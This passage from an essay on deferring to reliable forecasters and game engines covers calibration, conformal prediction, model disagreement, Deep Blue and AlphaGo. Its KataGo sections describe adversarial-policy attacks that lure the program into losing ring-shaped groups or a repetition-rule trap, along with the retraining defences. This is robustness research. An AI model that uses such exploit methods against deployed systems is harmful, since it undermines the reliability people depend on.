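where X is the information about the case, π(X) is the probability that the system announces, and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%.

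A forecaster can pass this test without knowing anything about particular days. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid describes a place where it rains on half of all days and a forecaster who always announces 50%. This forecaster is calibrated, even if the weather alternates between wet and dry days. A second forecaster, who has a crystal ball and always correctly announces 0% or 100%, is also calibrated. Similarly, the system above could be calibrated if it attached 95% to every answer, but it would be more useful if it attached 98% to ordinary cases and 68% to unusual ones.

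The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, does separate the two forecasters. The first scores 0.25 and the second a perfect 0. Dawid separates them by making calibration stricter. If we look only at every second day, the first forecaster still says 50%, although it rains on all of those days or none. The strictest version tests every group of days that one could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Dawid proved that if two forecasters with the same information both pass all these tests, their forecasts must converge in the long run.

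A forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite number of days and still pass the tests, so group frequencies do not determine a definitive probability for any single day. Also, no method is sure to pass whatever the weather does.

If we start from groups instead, we face the reference class problem again. Dawid's example is Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. We could estimate his risk of failing from his results in other exams or from other students' results in statistics. If Karl fails 10% of his exams and 40% of students fail statistics, the estimates are 10% and 40%, and neither uses everything we know.

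Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist and that a probability is always relative to some body of information. If someone's forecasts have survived many tests, we may have "some limited confidence" in the next one. As in Hájek's account, 95% and 68% can both be correct for the same case, relative to different information. An engine that always plays the same move in a given position is either right or wrong there, and any probability between 0 and 1 reflects what the onlooker doesn't know.

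*Does calibration mean what they say it means*, a 2024 philosophical critique, disputes the idea that calibration gives a risk score the same meaning for everyone who receives it. That idea assumes we can find the right reference class for each person. If we could, we would already know what each person's score meant and would not need calibration for that.

### Coverage on average

A system can give a set of answers that is likely to contain the right one, instead of attaching a probability to one answer. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, lets almost any prediction program do this.

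Suppose a clinic has a program that predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The clinic tests it on 99 patients whose data weren't used to build it, and sorts the 99 errors by size. If the 95th smallest error is 6 mmHg, the clinic gives each new patient a range that extends 6 mmHg on either side of the program's prediction. A new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the range contains the true result. The 95% chance holds even if the program predicts poorly, but the ranges will then be wide.

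The resulting guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where C(X) is the set of answers given for a case with features X, Y is the true answer, and α is the accepted error rate. It requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Premise 2 makes a similar demand in looser terms. If the clinic starts treating a different population, the ranking argument no longer applies.

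The probability in this formula is an average over patients, and the error rate for a particular group can differ substantially from the average. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) applied the method to a standard collection of 4,601 emails with a target error rate of 5%. Over eight random divisions of the data, the average error rate was 5.75%, close to the target, but it was 3.64% for legitimate messages and 9.06% for spam. When Vovk ranked the errors for the two kinds of message separately, the rates became 5.10% and 5.15%.

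### Coverage for each case

A patient would prefer a guarantee for people with exactly the same features:

P(Y ∈ C(x) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

for almost every x. Statisticians call this conditional coverage, and the guarantee on average marginal coverage. Vovk proved that no method can provide conditional coverage for every possible distribution of the data unless its answers are uselessly vague. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved a similar result. If the answer is a number, the ranges must be infinitely long. For yes-or-no questions with a 95% target, each answer must appear in the set at least 95% of the time, so the set must contain both answers at least 90% of the time.

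Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) give a short proof in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. They consider a patient whose exact combination of features has no chance of appearing among earlier patients, and imagine two worlds that differ only for people with that combination. In the first world the drug lowers their blood pressure by about 12 mmHg, and in the second the result could be anything. Data from earlier patients look the same in both worlds, so no method can use those data to distinguish the two. To be right 95% of the time in the second world, a method must usually give an enormous range, so it must do the same in the first. If the possible results lie on a limited scale, such a method's ranges are on average no shorter than those of a method that ignores the patient, gives the whole scale 95% of the time and gives an empty range otherwise.

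A defender of the argument from reliability can fairly reply that the second world is far-fetched, on the assumption that patients with similar features usually respond in similar ways. The theorem only rules out methods that make no assumptions about the distribution, and conditional coverage is possible with suitable ones. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook prediction interval achieves it exactly if the outcome depends linearly on the features, with normally distributed noise of constant size. Lei and Wasserman's method approaches it as the data grow, if the distribution is smooth enough. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) gives a bound for one case based on its nearest neighbours, under assumptions about how outcomes behave nearby.

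If the assumptions are wrong, more data may not help. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) gives the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a wave. Conformal prediction still keeps average coverage at the target, but coverage at a particular x can stay far from it however large the sample becomes. According to *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026), the practical aim is to keep the guarantee on average and approximate coverage for each case as well as possible.

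The theorem doesn't strictly apply to chess, because the number of possible positions is finite. Vovk notes that if a case can recur, a method can rely solely on earlier identical cases, given enough of them. That may work for popular opening positions, which occur in thousands of games, but not for the position before 25.a4. Assuming that similar cases have similar answers is also riskier in chess, where positions that look alike can have opposite results.

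Suppose a system has a 95% chance of being right in every single case. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, showed that if exact cases never recur, no amount of data can confirm this with a narrow interval around 95% for each case without assumptions about the data's distribution. Even if the intervals only have to be correct for 95% of cases on average, their average length must be at least 0.5, half of the scale from 0 to 1, whatever the sample size.

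A 95% average success rate does not guarantee a 95% chance of success in each case. The same results could come from a system that has a 95% chance of success every time, or from one that is certain to succeed in 95% of cases and certain to fail in the other 5%, with nothing to show the user which kind of case they have. If each case occurs only once, no record of past results can distinguish the two systems.

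### Guarantees for groups

Since a guarantee for every case is impossible, one could ask for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. An easy way to get this is to raise overall coverage to 99.5%, which by the α/δ rule ensures at least 95% coverage in every such group but requires larger prediction sets. Barber and colleagues proved that, without assumptions, no method can do essentially better. The difficulty is that "every group" includes arbitrary collections of people who have nothing in common.

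The task becomes manageable if someone names the groups in advance. Vovk handles groups that don't overlap, such as spam and legitimate mail, by ranking each separately. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues calculate a range for each sufficiently large group the patient belongs to and use the widest. If women need a margin of 6 mmHg and people under 25 need 9, a woman under 25 gets 9. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, 2023) describes a method that guarantees coverage in each chosen group. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends such guarantees to overlapping groups that depend on the outcome as well as the features.

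Each group still needs enough cases. Vovk suggests avoiding categories with fewer than about 100. Twenty yes-or-no features produce about a million combinations, so 100 cases of each would require over 100 million cases. Barber and colleagues also show that if the collection of groups is too rich for the sample size, the problem becomes as hard as for arbitrary groups.

Multicalibration does something similar for probabilities. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, credit the idea to a 2018 paper by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. A forecaster is multicalibrated if its forecasts are calibrated within every group in a large collection of groups, which may overlap. A system that attached 95% to all its answers would fail this test if the collection included the ordinary cases and the unusual cases as separate groups. It would have to lower its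 figure for the unusual cases to 68%, or to a range of figures, each matching the success rate among the cases that received it.

Three papers from 2026 clarify how much data multicalibration needs. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves a lower bound that holds even for a small collection of groups. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* puts the requirement for averages at roughly 1/ε³, where ε is the tolerated error, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data, or 16 or 32 times as much for some more complex targets. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* shows that the data needed just to estimate an existing forecaster's multicalibration error grow at least as fast as 1/ε².

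These methods strengthen the argument from reliability. Knowing that the engine is right in 93% of positions where a strong player rejects its move supports premise 2 better than knowing its overall rate. But multicalibration does not determine which forecast to give in a single case. Dawid's two rain forecasters are both calibrated in every group of days with as many wet days as dry ones. If the collection consists only of such groups, both are multicalibrated, even though their forecasts differ by 50 percentage points every day.

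### Equally accurate systems that disagree

Statisticians call it predictive multiplicity when several models are about equally accurate overall but give different answers in individual cases. Suppose two systems each answer yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy, and their errors are independent. They are both right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%. In the remaining 18% they disagree, so one of them must be right, and by symmetry each is right in half of these cases.

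Now suppose that a patient tests positive for a disease on the first system and negative on the second. Applying the argument from reliability to each system alone gives a 90% probability that the patient has the disease and a 90% probability that the patient doesn't. These can't both be correct for someone who knows both results. The error is in premise 3, because the disagreement is further information and lowers the probability that each system is correct to 50%. Agreement would raise it to 81/82, or about 99%.

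A person who has consulted only one system can still use the 90% figure, which is an average over the cases where the other system would have agreed and the cases where it would have disagreed. If a system with 95% accuracy and an independent one with 90% accuracy disagree, the more accurate system is right in only about 68% of such cases (0.95 × 0.10 out of 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90).

Real systems seldom make independent errors, because their developers often train them on similar data. But however their errors are related, two equally accurate yes-or-no systems have the same number of cases that only they get right, so each is right in half of their disagreements. Dependence between their errors does affect how often they disagree, which for two 90% accurate systems can be anywhere from 0% to 20% of the time. It also affects how likely they are to be right when they agree. If they always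 fail together, that chance is 90%, the same as for either system alone.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that, across several medical tasks, models whose overall performance was statistically indistinguishable gave different predictions for the same patient. Models with greater capacity disagreed less, because they were more accurate. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work which found that disagreement is greatest near the boundary between two verdicts and disproportionately affects people from minority groups. The paper gives the example of a lender whose model refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would grant. If the lender defends the refusal by citing its model's record, the applicant can cite the other model's equally good record.

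One response is to report the disagreement. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, 2026) proposes "conflict ratios", which measure how far models disagree about one person. Organisations using AI systems under the EU's AI Act could then judge whether an output is reliable enough for that person. The ratios would give users some of the information that premise 3 requires, but would not reveal cases where all the models make the same mistake.

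### Using a disagreement to improve the forecasts

Roth and colleagues argue that when two equally accurate models have large disagreements, we can use those disagreements to improve at least one of them. Suppose two models forecast each patient's probability of recovery. The procedure puts the patients for whom the first model's forecast is clearly higher in one group, and those for whom it is clearly lower in another. If the models disagree about many patients, at least one group is large enough for us to measure its true recovery rate.

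Suppose the first group contains a tenth of all patients, and 50% of them recover. The first model's forecasts for this group average 80% and the second model's average 40%. The first model's average is further off, so the procedure lowers all of its forecasts for the group by 30 percentage points, which reduces its Brier score by 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009. The procedure then compares the models again and repeats the step. Each correction reduces one model's error by at least a set amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the process must end, which happens only when the models nearly agree about nearly everyone. The amount of data needed does not depend on how complicated the models are.

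Two equally accurate models can still disagree in practice because developers usually look for the best model of a particular kind, such as a decision tree of limited depth, and the procedure for correcting the models may produce ones that are no longer of that kind. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) therefore treats the procedure as a solution when developers don't need to stay with one kind of model.

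Roth and colleagues say they guarantee that models will agree, not that their forecasts will be true. The data would look the same whether every day had a 50% chance of rain or God had picked the wet days at random before the start of time. Two models that both say 50% agree perfectly, but in the second case both are wrong about every day, because each day's chance of rain was already 0% or 100%. Forecasts that nearly agree may also lead to opposite decisions. If a lender refuses anyone whose chance of repaying is below 50%, it will refuse an applicant given a 49.5% chance but not the same applicant given a 50.5% chance.

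The procedure may also leave a few people about whom the models still differ widely. Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, who is among the last 1% and has little reason to care that the models agree about everyone else. They reply that because such people are rare, it is practical for an institution to treat them differently, by sending their cases to a panel of experts or by using the forecast that favours them. This is a sensible policy for the institution, but it does not rely on either model's record. Kasey's probability remains unknown, and one model's overall accuracy gives him no reason to accept its forecast over the other's.

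## Game programs and moves that look like mistakes

When two equally accurate systems give different answers to yes-or-no questions, each is right in half of those cases. If one is much stronger, the disagreement is weaker evidence that the stronger one is wrong. If a club player thinks Stockfish has blundered, the player has probably missed something. But the objection is still information about the move, and premise 3 holds only if such information doesn't change the odds that the move is good. Whether it does depends on how often the critic also objects to good moves.

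### The claim that the critic must be wrong

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Professionals thought several of AlphaGo's moves in the first two games were mistakes, but AlphaGo won both games.

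Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, drew a general rule from this. If you think X is the best move and the program plays Y, you should conclude that X was worse or Y was better than you thought, rather than that the program made an inferior move. He accepted that AlphaGo did not play perfectly, but argued that human professionals could not tell which of its moves were imperfect.

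The rule relies on his idea of efficiency, which Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines relative to an observer. An agent is efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. For decisions, this means the agent's choice always serves its own goals at least as well as the best alternative you can think of. The idea is modelled on the stock market, where share prices are often wrong, but someone with only public information cannot reliably tell whether a heavily traded share is underpriced or overpriced.

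Because the definition mentions an observer, a chess program can be efficient relative to a club player and inefficient relative to a grandmaster with hours to think. Arbital takes roughly this view, advising ordinary people to treat a modern chess program as efficient but allowing that some human may have found a better move. Yudkowsky's post applies the rule in chess even to the smartest human. Arbital's more cautious view fits better with apriiori's observation that strong engines sometimes give substantially different evaluations. If one engine rates a move as winning and another rates it as losing, one of them is wrong, and a human who agrees with the other is right.

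After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note saying that the way it lost had at least partly invalidated the post, though he still held the claim for chess. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand, but a few really were stupid. Someone following his rule would judge both kinds of move the same way.

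### How much an objection should count

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a move is bad when a critic objects to it. Suppose a program makes a bad move 2% of the time, and the critic objects to 90% of its bad moves and 10% of its good ones. Out of 1,000 moves, the critic objects to 18 of the 20 bad ones and 98 of the 980 good ones. So 18 of the 116 objections are correct, and a move the critic objects to has about a 16% chance of being bad.

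If the critic objects to only 1% of good moves, there are about 10 false alarms instead of 98, and an objection means a 65% chance of error. The general formula is

P(bad | objection) = eh / (eh + (1 − e)f)

where e is the program's error rate, h is the share of bad moves to which the critic objects, and f is the share of good moves to which the critic objects. With these values of e and h, an objection is more likely right than wrong only if f is below about 1.8%.

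Premise 3 fails for both critics, because an objection raises the chance of error from 2% to 16% for the first critic and 65% for the second. The premise would hold only if a critic objected to good and bad moves equally often. But the conclusion can still be true when premise 3 fails. Someone who always sided with the program against the first critic would be right about five times in six, so Yudkowsky's rule is a decent rule of thumb there. It is a bad one for the second critic, whose objection means the move is probably a mistake. If a critic doesn't object, the chance of error falls to about 0.2%.

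As programs improve, the calculation favours Yudkowsky more. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, even the critic who objects to only 1% of good moves is right in 8% of objections. A stronger program will probably also play more good moves that the critic can't follow, which would lead to more false alarms.

A second opinion can help. If two critics of the first kind both object to a move, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that the move is an error is 62%. Real players learn from the same books and engines, so they will often misjudge the same moves, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than this figure suggests.

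The reason for the objection also matters. Someone who has found a forced loss of a rook will raise fewer false alarms than someone who merely dislikes the look of a move. Gukesh did not play 25.a4 because he could not find a continuation after the reply g6. Suppose strong players have this trouble with 90% of bad moves and 60% of good moves that are hard to understand. His doubts would then raise the chance of error only from 2% to 3%, which barely weakens the case for the move.

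All these rates are invented. Measuring a critic's real false alarm rate requires knowing which disputed moves were good, and for most positions nobody can look that up.

### Deep Blue's 44th move

The best-known story about a misread computer move comes from May 1997, when Garry Kasparov played a six-game rematch against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Near the end of the first game, Deep Blue was losing and moved a rook to d1 (44...Rd1). Kasparov replied, and the computer's team resigned. In the popular version of the story, a bug caused the move, but Kasparov took it for deep insight and never recovered his confidence.

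Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, described the bug to Foo in the radio piece *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. He said that the computer had been calculating a move that would prolong the game but switched to a random one at the last second. His colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu gives a similar account in the book *Behind Deep Blue*. The same fault had made a smaller version of the program throw away a pawn in a training game, and a team member fixed the bug on the night after game 1.

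In the online discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Hyatt, an experienced chess programmer who wrote the engine Crafty, at first called the story of a random move nonsense. He changed his mind after another participant quoted Hsu's book. According to a third participant, Hyatt had earlier suggested that the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue could see, which would have required an extraordinarily deep search. If that account is right, Hyatt had briefly made the same mistake that the story attributes to Kasparov.

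The evidence about Kasparov himself is much weaker. Boyd (2015) traces the claim to the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote that the move convinced Kasparov that "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence". Campbell told Foo he had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move, but he presented the move's effect on Kasparov's later play as his own theory. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard, speaking with Kasparov's permission, told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had not affected him.

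Deep Blue's designers had known about the bug for over a month, so they had good reason to suspect that a move that looked senseless really was. An outsider without that information could reasonably have given more weight to the computer's strength. Premise 3 of the argument from reliability can therefore fail for one observer and hold for another looking at the same move.

Premise 2 fails too. Deep Blue's reputation rests on moves it chose by searching millions of positions a second, and a random move comes from a different type of process. The move also may not have been an error by Anderson and colleagues' definition, because a player in a lost position cannot make the result worse.

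### The disputed moves in game 2

Kasparov began to suspect in the second game that humans had helped the computer, though accounts often confuse that game with the first. Finley, writing in *Wired*, places the suspicious move at the end of game 1 or the start of game 2, "depending on who's telling the story". ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* dates Kasparov's suspicions to move 36 of game 2. Hyatt examines the next move, 37.Be4, in which Deep Blue moved a bishop to e4 instead of attacking with the queen on b6.

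According to Hyatt, Kasparov was sure that the queen move won a pawn and that any computer would play it. Deep Blue's log records that it preferred the queen move for the first part of its search. When it looked one step deeper, the queen move's score dropped from 55 to 32, and it switched to the bishop move, which scored 37. Crafty, running on hardware some 15 years newer, made the same switch within half a minute. The margin was small, and both evaluations come from programs. Even so, this is a good example of Yudkowsky's rule, because Kasparov preferred the queen move, Deep Blue played the bishop move, and the queen move turned out to be worse than Kasparov thought.

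The rule failed seven moves later, when Deep Blue moved its king to f1 (44.Kf1). Kasparov resigned after one more move by each side. According to *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, his friends told him the next morning that he could have forced a draw by giving check repeatedly. In a documentary, Greengard called the king move a terrible error. He told Foo that Kasparov would have tried for the draw against a human, but assumed a computer would never allow it. If the analysis from that time is right, Kasparov underestimated Deep Blue at move 37, then lost half a point by overestimating it at the end.

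### AlphaGo's moves 37 and 79

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, much farther in than a human professional would normally play there. Some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. DeepMind later reported that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move.

This figure came from AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the program that suggests moves, which DeepMind had first trained to predict moves in human games. People sometimes quote it as if it were the chance that the move would work, but a separate value network estimated the chance of winning. A move that humans would very rarely play can still be the best on the board.

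With 36 stones already played, about 325 points were empty, so someone placing a stone at random would choose that point about 30 times as often as a human player was estimated to. This suggests that experienced players actively avoid such moves. Like a critic's objection, their avoidance is evidence against the move, but only to the extent that they avoid bad moves more often than good moves they aren't used to playing. AlphaGo won the game, which is weak evidence that the move was good.

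Move 79 of the fourth game is the opposite case. It was AlphaGo's bad reply to Lee's 78th move, a surprising wedge in the middle of the board. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported that the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79 and that the figure collapsed only around move 87. Until then, anyone who checked the program's own estimate would have seen no sign of trouble.

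One loss after the value network estimated a 70% chance of winning does not show that the network was badly calibrated, but it does show that a program's confidence is a poor check on its own move. AlphaGo used the value network to choose its moves, so if the network misevaluated a position, the result could be both a bad move and a reassuring estimate. The estimate is therefore not an independent check on the move.

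### Safe moves that count as errors

A critic who measures the wrong thing can also object to good moves. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 games from computer tournaments with 200 games between human professionals. The tournament programs ranged in strength from amateur to superhuman. The researchers used KataGo, a very strong Go program that anyone can download, to judge every position. They counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points compared with KataGo's choice.

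By this measure, the programs made errors on 21% of their moves and the professionals on 5%. Cerioli and colleagues give two reasons for this strange result. A program that aims only to win, whatever the margin, will give up points for safety once it is well ahead. Programs also tend to play on in hopeless positions, where professionals would resign, and to try invasions that are unlikely to work.

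Suppose a program is 20 points ahead and can give up four points to remove the last danger to one of its groups. The move raises its chance of winning from 98% to 99.5%, but the study's measure counts it as an error. AlphaGo's play caused the same confusion in 2016. Yudkowsky suggested that AlphaGo chose moves only to win, even by half a point, and that professionals who looked for a visible lead in territory therefore underestimated its position.

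Cerioli and colleagues then kept only the part of each game before either side's chance of winning first rose above 90%. In these contested positions, the programs made errors on 2.1% of moves and the professionals on 4.4%. The restriction cut the programs' error rate by a factor of ten and reversed the order of the two groups. Any error rate for Go programs cited in support of premise 1 therefore depends on what counts as an error and which positions are included.

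The lower figure also has problems. KataGo evaluates the moves, and its evaluations may favour programs built in a similar way. Games between programs also tend to become one-sided early, so openings, where errors are rarer, probably make up more of their contested positions. But Cerioli and colleagues report that the programs' error rate stayed low throughout the game, so the mix of positions is unlikely to explain the whole difference. They add that programs like KataGo can systematically misjudge certain arrangements of stones.

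### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such arrangements. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, by playing it repeatedly against that copy. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

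The best adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing at a level well beyond the best humans. The adversary plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs beat it easily, but it wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, which it then surrounds and captures.

Elo ratings can't represent this result. Under the Elo formula, a 97.3% score means the adversary is about 620 points stronger than KataGo, which is stronger than any professional. Yet amateurs beat the adversary. Bertrand and colleagues warned that strength can't always be measured on a single scale, and this is an extreme case.

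KataGo loses to the adversary less often when it searches more, but it still loses most games. A Go program's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of times it examines a position before choosing a move. The 97.3% result was against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary won 72% of games. Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at that setting, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%.

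During these games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the end. The estimate often collapsed just one move before KataGo lost the ring. It was wrong at near certainty for most of the game, while AlphaGo's value network had wrongly estimated a 70% chance of winning for only a few moves.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have used similar attacks against several other leading programs.

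This refutes the efficiency claim for KataGo, at least relative to anyone who has learned the trick, because they can systematically predict that KataGo will misjudge a certain kind of position. The market analogy also suggests why the flaw survived. When traders spot a predictable mistake in a share price, they profit from it, and their trades remove the mistake. Similarly, KataGo trains by playing against itself, which helps correct weaknesses that its opponent exploits. But the opponent is a copy with the same weaknesses, and a flaw that neither copy exploits doesn't lead to the losses that would correct it.

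In Bayesian terms, an attack on a large ring raises the prior probability of error. With a 2% error rate, as in ordinary positions, an objection from the critic who objects to 90% of bad moves and 10% of good ones meant a 16% chance of error. If KataGo goes wrong in 70% of positions where someone is attacking a large ring, the same critic's objection there means a 95% chance of error. An amateur's warning that a group is about to die therefore deserves very little attention in an ordinary position, but a great deal when the group is a large ring under attack.

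A second engine may not help much either, because it may have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues' adversary trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but much higher than you would expect from a player that loses to amateurs.

### What retraining fixed

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which an attack on a ring was already under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against that version with 4,096 visits per move.

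Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer versions of KataGo with more than twice as much of this defensive training. They also tried two defences of their own. One was to alternate, for nine rounds, between training an adversary to find new attacks and training KataGo to resist them. The other was to replace KataGo's network with one of a different design, a vision transformer, in case the old design was causing the weakness. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

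| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
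| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rows involve different adversaries and amounts of search, so the table does not measure exactly how much each defence helped. Some attacks also succeed less often when KataGo searches more. One adversary beat the version from the arms race in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Still, every defended program remained vulnerable to some version of the ring attack, which a beginner can easily be taught to avoid.

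Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness. One adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needed to recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade it. KataGo's developer had trained it under this rule, and its network's input even marks the moves the rule forbids.

Defending against a known attack was fairly easy. Each version in the arms race learned to win at least 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained against, but a newly trained adversary could usually find a variation that worked. So a good record against all known attacks, which would normally be strong support for premise 1, gives little assurance that the program will beat an opponent who has studied it since.

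The newest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues targeted dates from May 2024, and later versions may be harder to beat. Cerioli and colleagues, who used a more recent release in 2026, still list this type of weakness among the limitations of using KataGo as a judge.

### A human match in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match where he started each game with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a human might need six extra stones. Shin won the deciding game through ordinary good play, concentrating on territory and avoiding aggressive fighting, rather than through a trick like the adversary's.

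The result is weak evidence of how the two compare. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about 22% of the time, and Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap. KataGo also had only 20 seconds per move.

The match produced some disagreements over single moves. In the first game, KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of Shin's corner stones. In *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Son quotes Shin as saying that the move may have been a mistake of about one point, but that it made a month of preparation useless. KataGo won the game. Shin may have been right that the move lost a point, and it may still have been an excellent practical choice, though it probably upset his preparation by accident.

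In the second game, Shin had to choose between connecting his stones and cutting through a large white group. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo calculated a lower chance of winning if he cut. Shin cut anyway and won by 4.5 points. His victory doesn't prove that the cut was the better move, just as AlphaGo's victory didn't prove that move 37 was.

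Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in Chinese, describes how the argument from reliability affects human players. When a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its human opponent feels almost certain that it has a follow-up ready, and so plays more cautiously. The opponent is usually right. But a program with this reputation will sometimes get away with a real mistake, as Deep Blue did when Kasparov resigned.

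### How far ordinary play is covered

Premise 1 still holds for ordinary games despite KataGo's weaknesses. If a ring attack decided one ordinary game in 10,000 and KataGo lost every such game, its success rate would fall by only 0.01 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice in its results. KataGo came out in 2019, and many players, including professionals, practised with it and used it for analysis. But Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did.

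This undermines premise 2, because a success rate from ordinary games applies to a new game only if the new game arises in roughly the same way. An opponent who knows the trick can make a one-in-10,000 position come up in nearly every game, without playing well or making KataGo any weaker. So whether the success rate applies depends on who or what produced the position, and whether they had a reason to look for one that the program misjudges.

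Gukesh and Sindarov were trying to beat each other, and neither had any reason to steer the game towards a position that would fool Stockfish. The Go results therefore give little reason to doubt 25.a4. They also may not apply to chess engines. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and suggest testing their attack on strong programs in other games.

Ordinary play could still contain weaknesses that nobody has noticed. People usually look for a strong engine's mistakes by checking its moves with another strong engine, or with the same one given more time. This catches mistakes caused by too little search, but it can miss those that the engines share. People can easily recognise a ring of stones once someone has pointed it out. If the engines shared a misjudgement that no human could see either, it would not show up in their records, and a critic who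 objected to such a move would appear to be wrong.

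## Expert judgement: when to defer and when to override

Premise 1 is fairly easy to check for chess engines and Go programs, because they play thousands of recorded games. Few human experts have such a record. Hospitals seldom count how often a nurse's hunches turn out to be right, and firefighters often judge a captain by asking whether a fire would have spread less under someone else. People who rely on experts therefore have to judge premise 1 partly by whether the expert had a real chance to become reliable.

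### When experience produces skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to determine when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Klein had spent much of his career studying successful experts, while Kahneman had spent much of his showing how intuitive judgement fails. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition develops only in environments regular enough to provide reliable cues, and only in people who have had enough practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those cues.

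Commanders of fire crews meet both conditions. Buildings probably give early signs that they are about to collapse, and commanders soon find out whether their judgement was right. Klein's team found that commanders usually considered only one option, not the two the team had expected. They recognised the situation from more than ten years of real and imagined fires, thought of a plausible action and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If not, they changed it or thought of another.

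Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers went through specific incidents with them and identified the cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Before this research, a parent's only reason to believe such a nurse was the nurse's general reliability, and the parent would have been right to believe the nurse on that basis.

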